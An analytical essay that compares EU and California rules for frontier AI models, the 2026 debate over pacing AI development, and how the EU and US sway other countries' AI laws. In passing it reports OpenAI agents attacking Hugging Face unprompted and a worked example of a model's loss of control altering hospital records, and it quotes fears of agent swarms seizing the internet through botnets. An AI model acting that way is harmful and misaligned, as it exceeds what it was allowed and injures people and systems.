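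Under California's SB 53, the incident probably counts as a loss of control that caused bodily injury. The company has to report it to the Office of Emergency Services by 19 October, 15 days after discovering it. The law doesn't limit this duty to incidents in California, so the hospital's location shouldn't matter. If the altered records had still put patients in imminent danger, the 24-hour deadline would also have applied.

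California requires a much shorter report, with the date, a plain description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. The company may amend the report later but has no duty to investigate the cause for the state. If the hospital had noticed the altered records before anyone took the wrong dose, the European deadline would still have been five days, but California would probably have required no report.

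### The breach and the penalties

The company doesn't report the incident to either authority until 25 October. Officials then discover that, before the release, the company skipped a test for hacking ability that it had promised in its own framework.

California's attorney general could sue over both the late report and the company's breach of its framework. Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, so the company would face up to $2 million if a court counted each failure once. SB 53 doesn't explain how to count violations. Its penalty section covers only large frontier developers, so a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must also report incidents but faces no civil penalty under that section for failing to do so.

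In the EU, the Commission would have to show that the company had broken the Act itself, because the Code is voluntary. Article 55 requires model evaluation and incident reports "without undue delay". Missing a five-day deadline by more than two weeks, after agreeing to it, would be strong evidence of undue delay. At 3 per cent of turnover, the maximum fine under Article 101 would be:

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

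Even if a dollar were worth a euro, this ceiling would be 300 times California's $2 million maximum. The actual fine might be far lower, since the Commission has to consider the gravity and duration of the breach, and there is no earlier fine under these rules to use as a guide. But even a twentieth of the ceiling would be €30 million, far more than California could impose for these two violations.

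The table sets out the main requirements for the larger model. "Code" marks the ones that come from the Code of Practice.

| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of training | To the Commission, within two weeks of knowing the model will cross the threshold | None |
| Safety framework | To the AI Office, within five business days of confirming it (Code) | On the company's website; changes published within 30 days |
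| Risk report at release | Full report to the AI Office by release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report (Code) | Summaries on the company's website by release |
| First incident report | To the AI Office within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm (Code) | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
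| Later incident reports | Every four weeks, and a final one within 60 days of resolution (Code) | Optional |
| Publicity of incident reports | Confidential | Exempt from public-records law; anonymised yearly summary |
| Outside checks | Independent evaluators test the model, with exceptions (Code) | No audit required; the company describes its use of third parties |
| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher: here €600 million | $1 million per violation |

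If the company hadn't signed the Code, it would still have to notify the Commission within two weeks, but the company and the Commission could disagree about how soon an incident report was due. California's rules are weaker, but their deadlines are more certain because the statute sets them all.

### Which duties match and which differ

A company that complies with the European rules would already meet most of California's requirements. Both places have nearly the same rules for safety frameworks. The company has to write a framework, follow it and review it at least once a year, and it has to cover dangerous capabilities, safeguards and the security of the model's weights. The reports at release also overlap. SB 53 lets a company include its transparency report in a larger document, so the company could publish a version of its European model report with the few extra facts California requires.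 A team that can report to the AI Office in five days can also meet California's 15-day deadline.

Complying with SB 53 wouldn't be enough to comply with the EU's rules. California doesn't require the company to announce a training run, give officials its unredacted test results or let outsiders test the model, and SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU's duties on copyright and on information for businesses that build on a model. The authorities' powers after the hospital incident differ even more. The Commission could demand documents, test the model itself and ask the company to withdraw it from the European market, and could fine the company if it refused. Under SB 53, California's attorney general could only sue for the penalty, and the model could stay on sale throughout the case unless the federal government used its export controls.

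## Whether either side is trying to slow development

The EU and the US both attach conditions to particular models, and both want their own AI industry to grow faster. No EU or US statute caps training compute, sets a maximum rate of capability growth or makes developers wait between models. People often describe Europe as slowing AI down and America as speeding it up, but the laws in force fit neither description.

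### What the laws limit

The AI Act's compute threshold determines which models come under the stricter duties, but it doesn't limit their size. A company that trains a model with 10²⁷ operations has the same duties as one that stops just above 10²⁵, and it can keep training after it notifies the Commission.

The Code of Practice comes closest to slowing development, because its test of acceptable risk applies to developing a model further as well as to selling it. If a model exceeded the company's own risk limit partway through training, the company might have to stop for weeks or months to add safeguards. It would not have to stop if its safeguards improved as fast as its models.

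The American state laws have even less effect on pace. A developer that publishes a safety framework and follows it can train models as fast as it can buy chips. Under Trump's June order, a developer can voluntarily give the government 30 days of access to a finished model while training the next one. Even the June export-control order against Anthropic didn't forbid training.

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China to slow the growth of AI capabilities there. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the restrictions would continue, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Anthropic credits these export controls with helping democracies keep their lead in computing power. The US government therefore accepts that limiting compute can slow frontier AI, but it applies the idea only to its rivals.

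In 2026 the US government also held back finished models more than the EU did, as the cases of Fable and GPT-5.6 show. The known pauses in training were the companies' own decisions. OpenAI stopped training GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, and Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next flagship model by at least six weeks.

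### Europe's attempt to speed up

At the Paris summit where Vance attacked European regulation, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI. Companies and investors had pledged about three-quarters of that, so the total reflects the EU's ambition more than its budget. The plan set aside €20 billion for "gigafactories", computing centres large enough to train frontier models. If these succeed, the EU will have helped create more of the models its strictest rules cover.

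The Commission has also tried to make compliance cheaper. In November 2025 it proposed a package of changes to its digital laws, including the AI Omnibus, and estimated that the package would save businesses and public bodies up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. With the Omnibus, the EU has eased the rules on ordinary business uses of AI while keeping those on the most capable models, which affect far fewer companies.

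### Calls for slower progress from American laboratories

The most prominent calls for slower progress in 2026 came from within the American companies building frontier models. On 28 July, their employees published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter that now has 1,386 signatures. They warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

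The letter's signatories wanted the option to slow down later rather than an immediate pause. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause". Asking only for that option helped the letter attract people who disagree about how urgent the danger is. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter, and OpenAI added that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

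thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gives a count from the day of publication. About 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. These are rough figures, because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, but most employees did not sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, thought the letter understated the danger. He argued that security measures and oversight would be useless once AI systems began improving themselves in earnest.

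On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI development to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since around the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

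Amodei proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with employee-level access, as bank supervisors sometimes do in banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He said pacing development didn't mean halting training, and committed Anthropic to the first step at once.

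Sam Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised the same access for evaluators at OpenAI. Amodei wanted government help to make some forms of coordination legal, because rivals that agree to limit their progress can look like a cartel. Altman replied on 13 September that companies could begin without an antitrust exemption or new legislation. The FTC's Andrew Ferguson warned the public to be deeply suspicious of AI companies that ask for such exemptions, according to Mediafax's *Zuckerberg se opune ideii de a încetini dezvoltarea AI*.

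Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected a coordinated slowdown. He argued that each laboratory has the responsibility and the incentive to go at a safe pace, because users won't want agents that ignore their instructions and companies are liable for harm. As an example, he said Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security without asking competitors to wait (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*).

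Customers can punish a company for a bad product, but they have little influence over models they never see. One of the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face was an internal prototype that the company said it never intended to release. Liability might help prevent some accidents of this kind, but only if victims can trace the harm to the developer and the developer can afford to pay for it.

Other critics question the companies' motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing down. Karpf doesn't think the industry should regulate itself. Amodei could be right about the danger even if a slowdown suited his company, but Karpf's point is a good reason not to let the leading companies set the limits.

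Amodei partly accepted this in a second essay on 30 November, saying that only a law could ensure widespread compliance. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he proposed compulsory risk assessments before each new training run and before companies use a model internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and a regulator could ban the release of any that were too dangerous. Such a law in the US could be stricter than the AI Act, which does not require approval before release. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied the same day by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become.

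In the same essay Amodei announced the six-week delay, from November to January, and said no safety incident had caused it. Smaller research projects continued and would make up for some of the lost time. He said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on security by January.

### Trump's refusal

Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay. He told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) quoted him as saying "I'm not going to stifle growth" of something bigger than the industrial revolution. He said he would encourage the technology, "not rein it in".

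Trump compared people who warn about AI to those who warn about climate change, whom he also considers alarmist. The comparison attacked their credibility but did not address the summer's incidents. In the passages that RedState published, he also promised to be "very careful" and said the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies would intervene if necessary. His position would allow action against a particular company or model, but not a limit on the industry's pace.

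### The argument against slowing down

The most common objection to slowing down is that a rival would catch up. If American laboratories slowed and Chinese ones didn't, China could take the lead, and the world would face the same dangers with a government that has less respect for individual rights ahead in AI. Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" the day before his UN speech, according to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*. Anthropic has made a version of this argument, writing that democracies must lead in AI and shouldn't make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

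This is a strong argument against one country stopping alone for a long time, but the July letter called for an international effort for that reason. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them could be better off slowing down together but any company that slows down alone loses ground. The usual remedy is an agreement the parties can enforce.

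A country with a lead can also delay somewhat without losing it. If the American lead were one year, a six-week pause would use up about a ninth of it. Amodei believes coordinated pacing could gain time without giving up the US lead, though outsiders can't measure its size precisely. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories copy its models' abilities through distillation, so they may also slow down somewhat if American ones do. They would still narrow the gap wherever they rely on their own research.

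China's first response to Amodei was hostile. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called his proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Such critics have some basis for this charge, because Amodei proposed that democracies coordinate first and his company supports the chip controls.

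Even so, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed at their September summit to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The agreement included a channel for AI incidents. In a November speech, Bessent said either side would be able to warn the other promptly of a serious incident (Sputnik, 2026, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*). He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

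Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Neither government has announced a limit on training or the pace of development. But the talks make it harder to argue that cooperation with China is impossible, and shared testing methods could later help each side check whether the other is keeping to an agreement.

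Opponents of a slowdown also say nobody could verify one. The signatories of the July letter concede that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of development, but they want governments to start building them. Training compute is a promising place to start with verification because frontier training needs many thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Some experts suggest a system like nuclear arms control, with inspections and limits on both sides.

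Training runs are harder to count than missiles because a data centre looks much the same from outside whether its chips are serving customers or training a new model. A limit on compute would also weaken over time, as any fixed threshold does, because better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less compute. Evaluators working inside AI companies could see much of what inspectors outside the building would miss, but no Chinese company has publicly offered to admit them. Governments could probably check a limit on very large training runs sooner than a limit on AI progress in general.

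The third objection is that delay leads to preventable deaths and slower economic growth. Amodei takes this seriously. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right about the benefits, even a short delay could lead to many deaths. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, says safety is an engineering problem, which he thinks reduces the need for a slowdown or new regulation, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

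Supporters of pacing reply that a delay postpones these benefits, while a large enough catastrophe could prevent them altogether. A rough calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths and a slowdown postponed this by one year, at a cost of 6 million lives. If the alternative were a risk of killing all 8 billion people, the delay would save more lives than it cost if it lowered that risk by more than:

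6 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.075 percentage points

If the catastrophe would kill 80 million people, a one-year delay would have to lower its probability by 7.5 percentage points to be worthwhile. People who think AI could cause human extinction therefore consider even a small reduction in risk worth the delay, while those who expect smaller disasters need much stronger evidence that it would help. The calculation leaves out economic growth and future generations.

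Nobody has measured how much safer a year's delay would make AI. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can now study misbehaviour in capable models. He believes a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about these dangers from the weaker models of that time. By his reasoning, a slowdown helps only if companies use the time for safety research, so a law that did nothing but limit training might achieve little.

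### Whether regulation has slowed Europe

Critics cite Europe as evidence that regulation slows AI. When Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice in July 2025, Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the rules would throttle the development and deployment of frontier models in Europe. He was predicting the effect of duties that had not yet begun, and his company wanted lighter rules.

Most of the best-known delays to AI products in Europe involved other laws. ChatGPT was offline in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023 because of a dispute with the data protection authority. Google dealt with questions from the Irish privacy regulator before launching its chatbot Bard in the EU that July, almost four months after its first release in the United States. The same regulator's concerns led Meta to pause its European plans for Meta AI in June 2024, and the assistant arrived the following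 March. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, when it held back its AI features, which reached European iPhones about five months after American ones.

All these delays came before the AI Act's duties for model developers took effect, so those duties can't have directly caused them, and repealing them would not have brought Bard to Europe sooner. European privacy and competition law can slow the release of an AI product, and the effect on users is the same whichever law is responsible.

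Research on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, provides better evidence of economic costs. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and estimated that the law drove out about a third of available apps and halved the number of new ones. Jia, Jin and Wagman found that venture investment in EU technology companies fell relative to the United States after the GDPR took effect. These studies show that a digital law can have large economic effects, but they don't measure the effect of safety rules that apply to a few dozen models.

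Investment figures don't isolate the effect of AI regulation, although they are often used to blame it. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, private AI investment in 2024 was $109.1 billion in the United States and $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom. The UK was outside the EU and had no AI Act of its own, yet American investment was about 24 times higher. Access to capital, computing power and large technology companies probably explains much of that gap. Privacy law could also have contributed, because the UK kept data protection rules close to the EU's.

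The Commission has been able to enforce the frontier rules only since August 2026, too recently to separate their effect on investment from that of other changes. To test the rules' effects fairly, researchers would have to compare when the same models were released in Europe and elsewhere, and ask developers which law caused each delay. They would also have to count any accidents the rules prevented, which are much harder to observe than late launches.

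### What the public wants

Americans have been more cautious than their president in polls that ask them to choose between speed and safety. Between 25 April and 5 May 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 US adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. Gallup didn't mention the possibility that China would move ahead.

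In a later poll, the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause, surveyed 2,000 US adults about superhuman AI between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Sixty-four per cent said that companies should not develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never develop it. The institute campaigns on this issue, and respondents had to imagine a technology much more capable than the models they used.

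People can support regulation without wanting to slow development. In August 2024 Pew Research Center asked US adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Fifty-eight per cent chose "not far enough" and 21 per cent "too far". Someone who wants stricter rules on privacy or deepfakes could choose "not far enough" without wanting slower progress on frontier models.

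Europeans also favour caution. In the EU's Eurobarometer poll from spring 2024, 84 per cent agreed that AI in the workplace requires careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. Gallup asked about the speed of development instead, so we can't tell from the two polls whether Europeans want slower progress than Americans do. All four surveys also predate the incidents of summer 2026, which may have changed people's minds.

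## How Washington and Brussels influence other countries' rules

The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules to places where EU law doesn't apply. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named it in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). The usual example is the GDPR. Companies changed how they handled personal data inside and outside Europe, and other governments passed similar laws. The United States has no federal AI statute for others to copy. It influences foreign rules mainly by offering or withholding things other countries want, such as access to its market, chips and AI models.

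### The five conditions

Bradford's theory explains how the EU can set a worldwide standard without persuading any other government to agree to it. In an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), she said that a regulator needs all of the following:

- a consumer market so large that global companies can't afford to leave it;
- regulatory capacity, meaning institutions that can write detailed rules and enforce them;
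- the political will to make those rules strict;
- targets that can't move away, such as consumers, who stay where they live, unlike capital, which can go to another financial centre;
- products or conduct that companies can't easily vary from one market to another.

Bradford thinks the last condition explains the most. Sometimes the law prevents companies from varying their conduct between countries. For example, two global companies can't merge in one country and stay separate in another. Sometimes the technology makes variation hard, or a single version is cheaper to produce. A company may also worry that its reputation will suffer if customers elsewhere learn that it protects Europeans better.

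Lawyers call it a de facto Brussels effect when companies follow EU rules in countries that don't require them to, and a de jure Brussels effect when governments adopt rules based on the EU's. The de facto effect can lead to the de jure one, because a company that already follows EU rules everywhere may lobby other governments to impose the same rules on its local rivals.

When an American company obeys the AI Act to sell a model in France, it is complying with the extraterritorial application of EU law, which Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* treats as separate from the Brussels effect. *Trump’s EU foreign policy, implicated scholarship and the ‘Brussels Effect’*, a critical essay from the University of Southampton, likewise says that the EU regulates its own market and that foreign companies doing business there have to comply. OpenAI's signature on the Code of Practice is therefore weak evidence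 of a Brussels effect. Better evidence would come from what OpenAI does for customers outside the EU, such as those in Canada or India.

### Whether frontier models meet the conditions

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) is a detailed early forecast based on the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, which had no special duties for foundation models. Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to apply EU rules abroad for some high-risk products, such as medical devices and software for managing workers. They said only that developers might do the same for foundation models, particularly if complying required fundamental changes to the model. Alex Engler, writing for Brookings, a Washington think tank, was more sceptical and expected a limited Brussels effect.

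Frontier models meet the conditions about the market fairly well. The EU has about 450 million consumers, who can't easily escape its rules, and a handful of multinational companies supply most of the models. These companies count on European revenue to help pay for training runs and data centres, according to The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe*. The EU's frontier rules are also stricter than anyone else's in most respects. Illinois requires an annual audit, which the EU doesn't, but Siegmann and Anderljung's theory needs EU rules to be stricter only on some points.

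The EU's regulatory capacity is more doubtful. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the draft gave officials strong legal powers, but they weren't sure there would be enough staff to use them. The AI Office is still short of people, though the Commission has proposed adding 38 to the office's staff of 145, according to Soares. A developer that expects few inspections has less reason to change its procedures to fit EU rules, let alone worldwide.

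Researchers disagree most about whether developers can comply separately in each market. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises both sides. Christoph argues that a company can sell an identical model everywhere and supply the full European documentation only in Europe, which costs little because the expensive part, building the model, is already done. Under the GDPR, by contrast, Christoph says companies had to rebuild the systems that stored and processed data, and then had no reason to run a weaker version elsewhere. Iradukunda argues that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that customising a model for each market would be so expensive that the Code would become the worldwide standard for companies that sign it.

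Whether an EU rule changes what a developer does outside Europe seems to depend on what the rule requires. Once a developer has tested whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the result applies to every customer. The developer also gains little by guarding only the European copy of the weights, because a thief needs just one copy. But it can send risk reports and incident reports to the AI Office alone. Safeguards could apply worldwide or only in Europe. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes it for everyone who uses that version, whereas a company could run a separate filter only for European users.

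### What developers do outside Europe

Frontier developers generally publish one main safety framework and one report on each major model, which people in any country can read online. This practice is older than the AI Act, although it resembles a Brussels effect. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023 and OpenAI followed in December, months before the Act entered into force. The experts who wrote the Code could draw on these documents, so some of the influence ran from American companies to Brussels.

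The full model report that a signatory sends to the AI Office is more clearly a product of the European rules, but the Code gives governments elsewhere no right to it. Companies can also write documents for a particular jurisdiction. In December 2025 Anthropic, which already had a general safety policy, published a separate framework to comply with California's SB 53. Christoph's account therefore fits the evidence on documents better than Iradukunda's.

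Smaller developers show even less sign of treating the AI Act as a worldwide standard. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) found that explicit references to the Act were rare in every type of repository on Hugging Face. Developers who mentioned it mostly claimed to comply or assigned responsibility to their models' users, and they wrote more about who was responsible than about how they complied. Some said the Act didn't apply because their model wasn't general-purpose. But developers can follow the Act without mentioning it, and its systemic-risk rules don't apply to most models on the site.

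A company can also respond to EU rules by releasing a model late in Europe or not at all. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, compared the release of 375 large language models in the United States, the EU and the UK between June 2018 and May 2026. Developers including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta delayed or withheld at least 11 per cent of releases in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK, according to tportal's *Zašto Europa kaska za SAD-om?*, a Croatian news report on the study. Meta had the highest rates, at 26 per cent in the EU and 15 per cent in the UK. GovAI attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation.

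Data protection law was the main regulatory obstacle to launching LLMs in Europe, as it was with Bard and Meta AI (Euronews, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, 2026). Models that handled images, audio or live video faced more trouble than text models. Anthropic launched the web version of Claude 3 Opus 71 days late in the EU. GovAI expects any effect of the Act to become visible only in the coming years.

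The EU and the UK have similar data protection laws, but the EU had more delays. GovAI's researchers think this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If they are right, the AI Office could reduce delays by giving developers clear answers early, without relaxing any of the Act's duties.

These figures support part of Bradford's theory, since developers rarely abandon the European market. They don't show that customers elsewhere receive a safer model because of European rules. When a developer delays only the European release, customers in other countries get the model before the company has satisfied European regulators.

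### Whether governments have copied the AI Act

European leaders hoped other governments would follow them. In 2019 Angela Merkel and Ursula von der Leyen called for a GDPR for AI, and EU policymakers have deliberately framed their policies in terms of the Brussels effect, as *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* observes.

Siegmann and Anderljung identified four ways the EU's AI rules could spread into other countries' laws. A government might adopt the EU's text because it seems well made, or because the EU has promoted it in international bodies. Companies that already comply might lobby for it, though the study found only one EU regulation, on environmental management, that had demonstrably spread this way. The EU could also make trade conditional on similar rules. Siegmann and Anderljung thought this implausible for AI, and they considered the US federal government much less likely than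 California to copy EU rules.

Few governments have copied the EU's AI Act so far. According to an article for CEPA, only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Peru has passed two AI laws that resemble the European model, but analysts doubt that it has the means to enforce them.

Schwab and colleagues examined individual legal provisions instead of whole laws, which lets them detect partial copying. Their sample covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions without a frontier developer of their own. They looked for provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting certain conduct and reporting serious incidents. By 30 July 2026, 16 of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were legally binding. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required developers to evaluate their models.

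Three-quarters of the binding instruments also didn't define general-purpose AI, the concept on which the EU's frontier rules depend. Other governments have taken up the same topics as the EU but left out its main duty on developers. They may have done so for practical reasons, since a country with no frontier laboratory can't easily supervise how a company trains its models abroad. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose views Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks such countries would do better to regulate how people and businesses use AI.

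It is harder to tell whether Brussels influenced California. SB 53 came less than three months after the Code of Practice and requires similar safety frameworks. But the state used Biden's compute threshold, and its terms "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" have no direct equivalent in EU law. California and the EU could both have borrowed the idea of a safety framework from the companies. The best example of governments copying frontier rules is within the United States, where New York and Illinois followed California.

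### Tariff threats

The Trump administration has threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations it considers unfair to American companies. The administration's clearest success was in Canada. On 27 June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over a Canadian tax on large digital companies. Two days later, just before the first payments were due, the Canadian government announced that it would repeal the tax. The tax was unrelated to AI safety, but the episode shows that a tariff threat can lead a country that depends heavily on the American market to abandon a law within days. In August 2025 Trump also threatened to restrict exports of chips and other advanced technology to countries with such taxes and regulations.

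The EU was more resistant. In its trade deal that summer, it agreed to buy more American energy and military equipment but made no concessions on technology regulation, according to an opinion article in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025). After the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus and looser data rules in November, Lutnick told European officials that this wasn't enough and that any relief from steel and aluminium tariffs would depend on further digital reforms, CEPA reported.

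The pressure went beyond tariffs. The administration's methods also included bans on entering the United States, investigations by embassies, export controls and social media campaigns, according to Ifri (2026), a French foreign-policy institute. Ifri also describes American efforts to work with European opponents of regulation, including businesses and far-right politicians. In December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who oversaw the EU's digital laws, from entering the country. That month the US Trade Representative named Mistral AI, France's leading model developer, among the European companies that could face restrictions in the American market.

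The US Supreme Court weakened the tariff threat on 20 February 2026, when it held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act doesn't authorise tariffs. Trump had used that law for many of his 2025 tariffs. In *The US Supreme Court Decision on Tariffs*, Risvas (2026) expected the practical effect to be limited. The steel and aluminium tariffs rest on a different statute, so the ruling didn't affect Lutnick's condition.

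In April 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, blamed the Digital Markets Act for "90 percent of issues" in US–EU cooperation on AI leadership. That summer the Commission nevertheless announced that it would fine Google €890 million under that law. Soares reported that Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". Within weeks, the Commission sent AI developers its first formal requests under the AI Act.

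It is unclear whether American pressure caused the delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules. World Commerce Review's *Europe’s regulatory double bind* cites a Reuters report that the Commission proposed the delay after objections from large technology companies, but concludes that public sources can't show how much outside pressure mattered. The technical standards that companies needed were late, and many European companies had also asked for more time. The rules for frontier models, which apply mostly to American developers, took effect on schedule. This counts against the idea that Washington dictated the changes, though American pressure may have made the Commission more willing to offer them.

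### Exports of AI systems and chips

The United States also offers rewards. In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, which set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security measures and applications for particular countries or regions. If the Commerce Department selects a package, the companies can get government help such as loans, loan guarantees and diplomatic support. In October 2025 the Department began asking industry how the programme should work.

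The programme doesn't require a foreign buyer to repeal or avoid an AI law, but the order requires the State Department to encourage regulation that suits American AI systems and to identify foreign rules that disadvantage American suppliers. A government that wants a package therefore has a reason to keep its rules light. The programme could also influence rules indirectly, since a country whose hospitals and ministries run on American systems may find it easier to adopt American standards. Trump's stated aim is to reduce the world's dependence on technology from America's adversaries, so a government could satisfy him by choosing American suppliers over Chinese ones and still keep a strict AI law.

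Chip licences give Washington more leverage because buyers have few alternatives to American designs. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have let 18 close partners buy advanced AI chips largely without limits and capped sales to most other countries. The country groups can't have depended on how strictly a government regulated AI, because Germany and France were among the 18 while Poland and Austria were not, and the same AI Act applies in all four.

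The Trump administration announced the end of that rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it, and negotiated with individual governments instead, including those of the Gulf states. In a joint statement with the United States that August, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements like the American ones to keep the technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". The United States had used chips to influence security rules, but the deal did not include the AI Act.

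### Reactions to the loss of Anthropic's models

In June 2026 foreign governments learned that Washington could also cut off access to a finished model. In his letter to Anthropic, Lutnick demanded nothing of these governments, and they could not have restored access by changing their own laws. Some European politicians concluded that Europe depended too much on American suppliers.

Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, wrote to Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen that the EU had been cut off overnight. He proposed that Europe try to attract Anthropic's headquarters by offering legal certainty, capital and access to its market. He said a technology that can be used only with someone else's permission is "a dependency". The Decoder described the plan as unrealistic, partly because Anthropic is committed to the United States and moving would risk retaliation from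 Trump.

Elina Valtonen, Finland's foreign minister, later made a broader case for European computing capacity in *Speech by FM Elina Valtonen at Chatham House, London*. She compared it to the grain, fuel and medicine that Finland stores for emergencies, and said Europe should make sure that "no critical piece can simply be switched off". She didn't mention the June order, so the order may not have been her reason. She also warned against overestimating the risk of being cut off, because suppliers facing competition have an incentive to keep serving their customers.

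Neither Pröll nor Valtonen responded by asking for stricter duties on frontier developers. Valtonen did argue that a government must test a model independently to know whether to trust its answers, which is a reason to fund public testing bodies.

Some businesses may turn to Chinese models instead. The investor Xiaoyin Qu suggested that companies could run them on their own chips and adapt them with their own data. The Decoder objected that this would replace one dependency with another. A company that has downloaded a model's weights can keep using that version whatever a foreign government decides, but it still needs chips and, eventually, a newer model. If many foreign customers switched, Washington would have less influence over them the next time it restricted an American model.

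### Who responds to which pressure

Companies respond fastest to a direct threat to their sales, as Anthropic did in June. The EU influences developers more slowly, through the value of its market, but it reaches many more of them. Its influence probably also improves some testing and security for customers outside Europe, because developers have little reason to repeat that work to a lower standard elsewhere. No public evidence yet shows how much of this improvement is due to the EU, rather than to American state requirements or to what developers would have done anyway.

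Canada's reversal on its digital services tax is the strongest evidence that tariff pressure can change a government's policy. Canada defended the tax until Trump broke off trade talks, then said it was dropping the tax so that they could resume. In most other cases, the effect of US pressure is harder to identify. The Commission had technical and domestic reasons to delay its high-risk rules, and a government that never passes a binding AI law may want to avoid a dispute with Washington, attract investment or wait until it understands the technology better.

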